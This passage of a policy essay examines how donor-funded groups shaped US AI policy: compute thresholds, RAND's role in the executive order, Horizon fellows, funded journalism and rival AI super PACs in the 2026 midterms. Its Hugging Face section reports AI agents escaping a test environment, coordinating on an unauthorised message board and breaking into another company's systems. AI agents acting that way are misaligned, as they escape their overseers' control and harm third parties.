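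The EU chose a lower threshold than the American order and attached heavier duties to it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) put the training compute of the most advanced models then available between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU rules therefore covered leading models that already existed, whereas the American order targeted the next generation. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes compute thresholds as the most popular way to decide which models a frontier AI law should cover.

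The figure of 10^26 outlived the executive order:

| Measure | Operations | Main consequence for developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Reports to the US government | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
| California Senate Bill 1047 (2024) | 10^26, plus a cost test | Safety protocol and ability to shut down | Newsom vetoed it |
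| US Framework for AI Diffusion (January 2025) | 10^26 | Export controls on model weights | The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | In force |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper, calls 10^26 an emerging standard and cites Anderljung and colleagues among the sources of the compute-based approach. But once a figure is in an official document, legislators can copy it without reading the research behind it. Some of the research also came too late to influence the executive order. Paul Scharre, whose work at the Center for a New American Security had been funded by Open Philanthropy, published his projections of future training compute in March 2024, and Heim and Koessler's paper followed in May.

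A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26. By the end of 2028, it forecast about 165 models above the lower threshold (range 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (range 45 to 148). The compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so about a year and a half of growth covers the tenfold gap between the two thresholds. Regulators who want to cover only a handful of companies have to raise the threshold or add another test, such as revenue.

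### RAND and the executive order

The 2023 paper and the executive order are similar, but this does not show that one led to the other. There is better evidence of contact between the White House and RAND, a large think tank that has advised the US government for decades.

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, described two grants that Open Philanthropy gave RAND that spring, $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both. He had recently worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and before that he was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million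 in 2021.

In October 2023 Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed" an executive action expected from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That December, Politico reported on RAND's part in the order. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), a Politico newsletter, credited Bordelon with finding RAND's "fingerprints" on it. According to CryptoRank's account of Politico's report, RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday acknowledged that staff had taken part in drafting the order and described this as a normal part of sharing research with policymakers.

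Later accounts differ over how much RAND contributed to the order. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting it, which could be true if other employees did the work. A September 2024 letter to Matheny, on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), alleged that RAND had an outsized role, especially in section 4, which contains the reporting rule. The letter attacked the whole order and criticized "woke" safety standards. It also included RAND's narrower account, that its staff had given initial recommendations for some provisions.

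An AI researcher whose remarks to Politico appear in Liberty Nation found even that narrower role troubling, arguing that a think tank does more than help an administration carry out its own priorities when it recommends the main provisions. This is a fair description of agenda-setting, although White House officials still chose which recommendations to accept.

The evidence supports the claim that people at a donor-funded think tank helped draft the order. But none of these accounts identifies who suggested 10^26, or shows that RAND would have given different advice without the grants. Hiday told Bordelon that RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis or conclusions. Still, at least one employee warned colleagues at a staff meeting in October 2023 that the link with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for objectivity.

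Licensing got less far, although its supporters' contact with Congress is better documented. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, wrote that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients to keep the document off the public internet. Hiday said this was because it was unfinished, and Alstott had noted that it was not a RAND report. Matheny also recommended licensing to a House committee, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework that September. Alstott and Matheny helped get the idea considered, but Congress did not pass it because it lacked the votes.

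### The Horizon fellowships

Donors also pay for staff to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and helps them find temporary posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Remco Zwetsloot had the idea while recruiting for CSET, where he met technical experts who wanted to work on policy but had no experience of it. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. It hosted the programme as a trial, with Zwetsloot in charge, until Horizon became a separate organisation.

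Zwetsloot explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works and how to write for officials. They then talk to possible hosts and take a placement if both sides agree. Fellows work full-time for a year or two and can switch between a think tank and government after the first year. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year plus help with health insurance, while recent graduates earned $70,000. Horizon kept salaries well below technology industry pay, partly because it wanted people who would later accept government pay.

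Moskovitz and Tuna have remained important donors to Horizon. The Washington Examiner reports that their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Good Ventures usually gives on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so the two are not independent donors. Horizon has also received millions through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy individuals. The Lonsdale and Amado family foundations have supported it too. When Bordelon asked in 2023 what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer.

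The programme is small but well placed. Bordelon counted more than a dozen fellows in October 2023. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated evaluation still online in August 2026, counts more than 50 and says everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors and based its assessment partly on interviews with fellows, so its praise should be treated with some caution. By late 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Defense and Commerce Departments, and think tanks including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

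Bordelon reported that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay people who work in Congress or federal agencies. An Open Philanthropy web page told applicants that the work could include drafting legislation and educating members of Congress. The host office decides what a fellow does, and much of the work has little to do with catastrophic AI risk. One fellow helped run a government programme that distributed free Covid tests and masks. Another, at the Senate Commerce Committee, worked largely on a law supporting semiconductor manufacturing and research, and later got a permanent job there.

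A fellow is a larger subsidy than a research paper because the office gains a full-time staff member. But the donor has less control than the lobbyists Hall and Deardorff describe, who can choose which allies to help and stop when they lose interest. A Horizon fellow takes instructions from the host office and may spend the year on something the donor does not care about.

### The dispute over the fellows' independence

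Bordelon's investigation made the programme controversial. Three senators leading work on AI legislation with Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who was preparing the licensing framework, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate meeting on AI with technology executives and researchers in September 2023.

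Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest, or draft legislation or advise lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest and described the fellows as staff the AI industry had inserted into Congress, but the money came from a philanthropic funder with links to AI companies, not from the companies themselves. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the connection to Open Philanthropy.

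Other critics worried more about what Congress would neglect. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest. If he was right, helping Congress with one part of the subject could mean that it never dealt with the rest.

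Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursues no particular policy goals, does not direct fellows to particular offices and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Horizon also refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that his organisation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even while it hosted the programme. He added that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Both men said that other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress.

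An August 2022 Open Philanthropy description of the fellowship complicates their answer about screening. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology, but also that it welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. This suggests that the funder at first hoped to attract people with similar interests, even if nobody tested their beliefs. The fellows disagree with one another, and some have published essays against heavy AI regulation and apocalyptic predictions.

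The congressional offices mostly said their own staff were in charge. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Senator Todd Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Bordelon showed that fellows had access to the people writing AI policy, but he did not identify any provision that existed because of a fellow.

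Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, and Horizon's profiles describe two fellows who worked on export controls elsewhere in government. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The Senate added the measure to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

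Companies also have far more money for federal lobbying than the donors first put into the fellowships. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on it in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). But that sum covers every issue the companies lobbied on, and fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings. Zwetsloot argues that Congress could better resist corporate lobbying if it had permanent technical staff of its own, and he has said he hopes fellowships like Horizon's will eventually become unnecessary.

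## Public campaigns and the response to AI incidents

Donors can pay for an adviser in a senator's office, but the senator still has to decide that AI deserves time this year. The American political scientist John Kingdon studied how officials make such choices, using 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that officials are most likely to take up a subject when three conditions coincide: they recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political moment is favourable, perhaps because of an election or a change in the public mood.

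These conditions develop largely separately. Specialists may refine a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it, and advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, promote it until a suitable problem arises. When the conditions coincide, a "policy window" opens, often briefly. A disaster can help open one, but Kingdon found that disasters rarely put a subject on the agenda by themselves. They usually had to confirm a worry that officials already had.

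Philanthropic money can draw attention to a problem and pay for proposals, but it has less influence over political timing. Kingdon's model is also easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any new law can be explained by saying that the three conditions came together. The model is more useful for identifying what each participant contributed than for proving who caused the result.

### Three open letters

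The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. FLI asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The leading laboratories did not pause, but in April twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded with their own letter. They disagreed with some of FLI's more alarming claims but shared its main concern, and they called for an international summit.

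In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who disagreed about regulation could sign it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament. The charity's lobbying arm had no proposal for addressing the risk until 2024, when it co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047.

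FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) went much further, calling for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Congress has not passed such a ban.

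The two letters of 2023 reached senior European politicians. It is harder to tell how much they added to the debate, because ChatGPT had come out only months earlier and legislators would have been discussing AI anyway.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Deborah Raji and other critics feared that warnings about extinction would distract lawmakers from AI's immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether such warnings distract the public. Their study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, appeared in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The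 researchers then measured how much participants worried about different risks.

Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against a simple version of the critics' argument, that fear of catastrophe makes people worry less about immediate harms.

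The experiments don't settle the argument about Congress, where the two subjects still compete for hearings. They also measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

### Polls and grants for journalism

Donor-funded groups commission polls to show politicians that voters agree with them. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute published a YouGov poll in which 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that FLI released alongside its superintelligence campaign, 64 percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Few people would tell a pollster they object to waiting for proof of safety, and they give up nothing by agreeing. Such polls can reassure a legislator that a bill won't be unpopular,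 but they don't show that supporting it would win her votes.

Donors also pay for reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a charity founded in 2022, trains reporters and places them in newsrooms for nine months. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000, according to the centre's *Fellowship* page. Past hosts include CBS News and Time. The *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry in Manifund's database of public grants lists about $26 million in grants to the centre between 2022 and 2026, 89 percent of it from Coefficient Giving.

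Tarbell has published rules to protect its reporters' independence. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that neither Tarbell nor its donors control what fellows write, according to the centre's website, and that the centre selects applicants for their journalism and knowledge of AI, "not ideological alignment". *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the centre also names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

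The disclosure rule failed in at least one case. In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. One of those non-profits, FLI, also funds Tarbell. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained privately about who had paid the reporter, but not about the reporting. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. Several news organisations told Tani that their own editors supervised the fellows, and he credited fellows with newsworthy stories, some positive about AI. He still thought editors should be wary of reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view.

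Rules about editing don't stop a funder from influencing coverage by choosing whom to pay. The newsletter writer amuseonx, in *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, compares Tarbell to a patron who never tells painters what to paint but hires only those whose pictures he already likes. The newsletter is strongly partisan, but the problem is real and applies to any editorial firewall. Tarbell also hopes to affect policy, and told applicants in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, its recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals".

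There is less evidence that the stories are slanted. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It did not compare these articles with those by other AI reporters at the same outlets, who may choose similar subjects. Its examples also included deepfakes, bigoted chatbots and the energy use of data centres, which worry many people who are not concerned about AI causing human extinction.

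Tarbell is now expanding from funding individual reporters to funding whole newsrooms. Roush's *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (2026) reported that Tarbell would give news organisations at least $10 million by the end of 2027, starting with $250,000 for a team at the public broadcaster NPR and $480,000 for a new show made with NPR. Recipients would make their own editorial decisions. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism charity, funds different stories. It gives each of its nine AI fellows up to $25,000 to investigate current harms, and its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) criticises technology companies for promoting "extinction narratives".

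### The Hugging Face incident

Officials in Washington were already familiar with AI risk from letters and news stories before they had a serious incident to respond to. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack.

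Two bills followed within days. Most of the dates below come from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and a critical investigation in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Known link to philanthropic funders |
|---|---|---|
| June | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release the Great American AI Act draft | Prominent safety groups opposed it |
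| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' part in the attack | None |
| 23 July | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act; Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | No evidence that donor-funded groups wrote either bill |
| 28 July | About 1,300 AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Encode, which donors fund, helped to organise it |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation | Coefficient is a major funder of Redwood |
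| About 9 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns about the race to build superintelligence | Encode's general counsel was among the first to share his post |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace | None shown; Anthropic is a company |

Congress could move quickly partly because much of the work was already done. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, so its sponsors had been working on it before anyone outside OpenAI knew what the company's agents had done. Lieu's bill responded directly to the incident, but the idea of a shutdown power was older. Senate Bill 1047 had a similar shutdown rule and the same $100 million cost test, and Jaan Tallinn's published list included off-switches. Lieu's office could have taken these ideas from public documents without help from a donor-funded group.

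Lieu's bill also fits the incident poorly. It covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, but the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Haste could explain the mismatch. It could also be an example of a pattern Kingdon observed, in which supporters of an existing proposal attach it to whatever problem has just appeared.

Donor-funded groups were more useful after the first week. Specialists at Redwood and METR examined the agents' behaviour and published a 91-page report within about five weeks. A Senate subcommittee later held a hearing on rogue AI, and three of its five witnesses came from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project, research groups that started with philanthropic money. Donors had spent years funding this expertise before senators needed it at short notice.

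Some lawmakers were already familiar with the argument that AI threatened human survival. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had convinced Representative Greg Casar of it. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a donor-funded charity, and used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came in to ask basic questions, such as how much time was left.

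Officials would very likely have acted without the donor-funded groups' campaigns, because an AI company's software had broken into another company, which is a matter for prosecutors and regulators regardless of their views on superintelligence. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI's disclosure. Without the donor-funded groups, Congress might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure, to be handled through cybersecurity rules and lawsuits. The groups helped officials see it as a warning about losing control of AI. This influence on the policy agenda is significant, but it has not yet produced binding law. On 26 November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

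### The Stanford Review's claim of coordination

The Stanford Review goes much further, alleging that effective altruists used the incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to build support for a government-ordered slowdown. Its evidence is the sequence of events, personal relationships and shared funders.

Some of the links are real. Encode's supporters include FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The other non-profit behind "Pacing the Frontier" is Guidelight AI Standards, and one of its leaders, Page Hedley, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy. But the letter openly named Encode and Guidelight as supporters. The newspaper cites the past jobs and political donations of Guidelight's leaders, but no grant to Guidelight. Hedley and his colleague Steven Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which could explain how they reached so many AI company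 employees.

The newspaper's best evidence concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the announcement within 15 minutes, including those of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Somebody had evidently arranged the interview beforehand, and the fast reposts suggest that a few sympathisers knew about the announcement in advance. But people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper first, and the announcement came seven weeks after the bills.

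The evidence for one coordinated plan is weakest in Congress. The FRONTIER Act came from a draft that prominent safety groups had fought, which would be an odd choice for a network directing events. The newspaper also points to Anthropic's campaign contributions to Lieu and Obernolte, but these are not philanthropic money and do not show who wrote the bills. Groups with similar aims prepared and then acted quickly when they saw an opportunity, as Kingdon would expect. The newspaper has shown that some of them worked together on publicity, but not that donors directed the campaign or planned it before the incident.

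### Public concern and the 2026 midterms

Public worry about AI was high by the November 2026 midterms, but voters worried about different things, and few treated AI as their main issue. The survival and job figures below come from the Democratic pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes. The other figures come from Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026).

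| What voters said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause widespread job loss within five to ten years | 80% | Shor, in Mowshowitz |
| AI is likely to be a possible threat to humanity's survival | 64% | Shor, in Mowshowitz |
| They dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby | 61% | Pew Research Center |
| AI is very important to their vote | 44% | Pew Research Center |
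| The economy is very important to their vote | 84% | Pew Research Center |

AI came eleventh of the 16 issues in Pew's survey, just behind gun policy. Fifty-four percent of Democratic voters called it very important, compared with 34 percent of Republican voters. Shor found that its importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, but it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues. On election day, most voters in an AP poll of about 80,000 named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

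Data centres had a more visible effect on the elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which they were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one in their community. The Week's *Data centers* reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures to limit or ban them passed.

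Anger at data centres is partly about AI itself. CBS found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. But many complaints were about electricity prices, water and noise. A council can address those by refusing planning permission or making developers pay more, without requiring anyone to test an AI model. Safety groups may gain allies from the movement against data centres, but its victories don't amount to support for their bills.

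Even the effect on individual races is uncertain. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* describes a New Jersey district where Representative Jeff Van Drew had supported an unpopular data centre. He won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026. But Democrats won at least 259 House seats that night, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, so Van Drew might have lost even without the data centre.

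## Election spending

Two rival networks tried to influence the 2026 elections. Public First backed candidates who wanted stricter AI rules, while Leading the Future backed those who wanted lighter ones. Public First received money from individual donors worried about AI risk, from Anthropic, and from undisclosed donors.

### From a donor to an advertisement

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group that passes money to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans; and Public First PAC, which supports both.

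A donor can give to Public First Action or straight to a super PAC, and the choice determines what voters can find out.

| Step | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| A donor gives to the 501(c)(4) group | Nothing, unless the donor or the group announces the gift |
| The 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC | Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings name the group, but not the people who gave to it |
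| A donor gives directly to a super PAC | FEC filings name the donor and the amount |
| The super PAC buys advertisements | FEC filings show the cost and the candidate; viewers see the super PAC's name |

Viewers may learn very little from that name. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that super PACs from both networks used generic names in Texas races, so voters could not easily tell that the money was connected to AI.

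In February 2026, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in corporate money and barred the group from using it to influence federal elections. By April, the group had passed at least $5.5 million to AI safety super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* concluded from the restriction that this money must have come from other donors, whom the group would not name.

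The six people who had given directly to the super PACs included two Anthropic employees, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. The largest individual donor was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

Anthropic's restriction limits how its own money can be spent, but that money can still free other funds for elections. For example, a group might have $10 million in unrestricted donations and need $10 million for staff and polling. If a company pays for those expenses, the group can spend the unrestricted $10 million on elections.

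By 30 June Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that the group could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election, federal, state or local. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but this appears to compare the company's July total with the group's June total. With the second gift included in both totals, Anthropic gave $40 million of at least $100 million, so more than half the money came from other sources. Nobody outside the group can say how much of that was philanthropic.

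### The argument over anonymous donors

Transformer, a Coefficient grantee, argued that voters should know who is trying to influence them. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it hid who paid for part of its election spending. Leading the Future, by contrast, named all the donors to its super PACs.

Cohen told Transformer that giving through a 501(c)(4) group "seems pretty standard". He donated because he was worried about the AI industry's political spending and wanted to counteract it. That doesn't explain why a donor would give anonymously, and Cohen himself gave $500,000 under his own name. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

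Leading the Future is also not fully transparent. It funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for a national AI law and probably has undisclosed donors of its own. The law bars government contractors such as the AI search company Perplexity from spending on elections, but Leading the Future received $100,000 through a legally separate entity, Perplex AI.

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, calls for stronger disclosure rules, better enforcement of super PACs' independence from candidates and, eventually, an end to unlimited election spending. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and treats both Anthropic's money and money from OpenAI's leaders as industry influence. That label is reasonable for company gifts, but it would be wrong for gifts from a donor such as Cohen if he has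 no stake in an AI company. When donors are anonymous, nobody can tell whether their money comes from the industry.

Personal gifts from company leaders are hard to classify even when they are public. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million. Both men could say they were acting for the public good, but the laws in dispute would affect their own wealth.

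### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its other main backers are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who together with their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The firm is an investor in OpenAI. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

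The Leading the Future network says it wants a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework" and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". In practice, it wants one federal law to override state AI laws (preemption). Anthropic (2026), the best-known backer of Public First, said in February that the group would oppose preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Critics say Leading the Future's support for regulation is only for show. It backs candidates including Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican who wants to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules.

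The new network copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates who were sceptical of the industry. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported that former Fairshake adviser Josh Vlasto helps to lead the network. Like Fairshake, it supports both parties, through a Democratic arm called Think Big and a Republican arm called American Mission. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that its advertisements focus on subjects voters already care about, such as immigration, and may not mention AI. One early advertisement called Chris Gober, a Texas candidate, a "Trump conservative" and referred only to "American technology investment".

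The network had less money than its headline total suggests. In April it claimed to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but this apparently included pledges. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported that the network had $70 million on hand in February and tens of millions more in commitments. The Brockmans later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

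### Guardrails Alliance

Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, in June 2026 explicitly to oppose Leading the Future. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that the group had about $5 million from technology workers, trade unions and parents, and hoped to raise $15 million. By October it had raised $11.7 million through the super PAC and a 501(c)(4) group, according to Curi (2026) in *AI safety money floods into political races*. The combined figure doesn't show how much came from donors who could remain anonymous. Unions spend money in their members' interests, so only part of the total could count as philanthropy.

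In October the group announced $1.2 million of advertising against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. They were Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez in California (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reported that Flint and Gomez lost (*Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Some Democrats had objected to the group's willingness to attack members of their party, because it might help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI.

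### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the two main networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for the House seat that Jerrold Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target in November 2025, when he was far from being the frontrunner. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped Bores by drawing attention to him.

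Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, calculated from FEC records, which was 42 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future may have helped keep a prominent advocate of regulation out of Congress, but it did not replace him with an opponent of regulation. Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one, but its candidate still lost. Nobody can say how Bores would have done without either network, since the first attack raised his profile and the money for him may have helped him finish second.

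The primary made fundraising harder for the winning side. OpenAI employees protested, and the Brockmans dropped their second gift. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only named donor to Leading the Future's Democratic arm, said in October that he would not give again. Public First Action, by contrast, raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the other side's spending.

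### Counting the November results

Both networks claimed success in November. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, counted ten winners among Public First's 17 congressional candidates (59 percent) and 41 winners out of 48 for Leading the Future (85 percent). Two of Leading the Future's races had no declared winner then. One was in Mississippi, where Republican Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026), so the network's final total is 41 or 42.

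Counts of election spending vary because they cover different groups and races. The largest count combines spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries. It comes from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* by Molly White (2026), who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | Over $63M for Public First; at least $54M for Leading the Future | Midterm spending; Public First's figure is its own |
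| Sledge | $50.7M | Both networks, primaries only |
| White's tracker, in Stan | $79M | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats |
| Curi | $48M | Safety groups and individual donors, up to mid-October |
| White | $250M | AI and cryptocurrency together |

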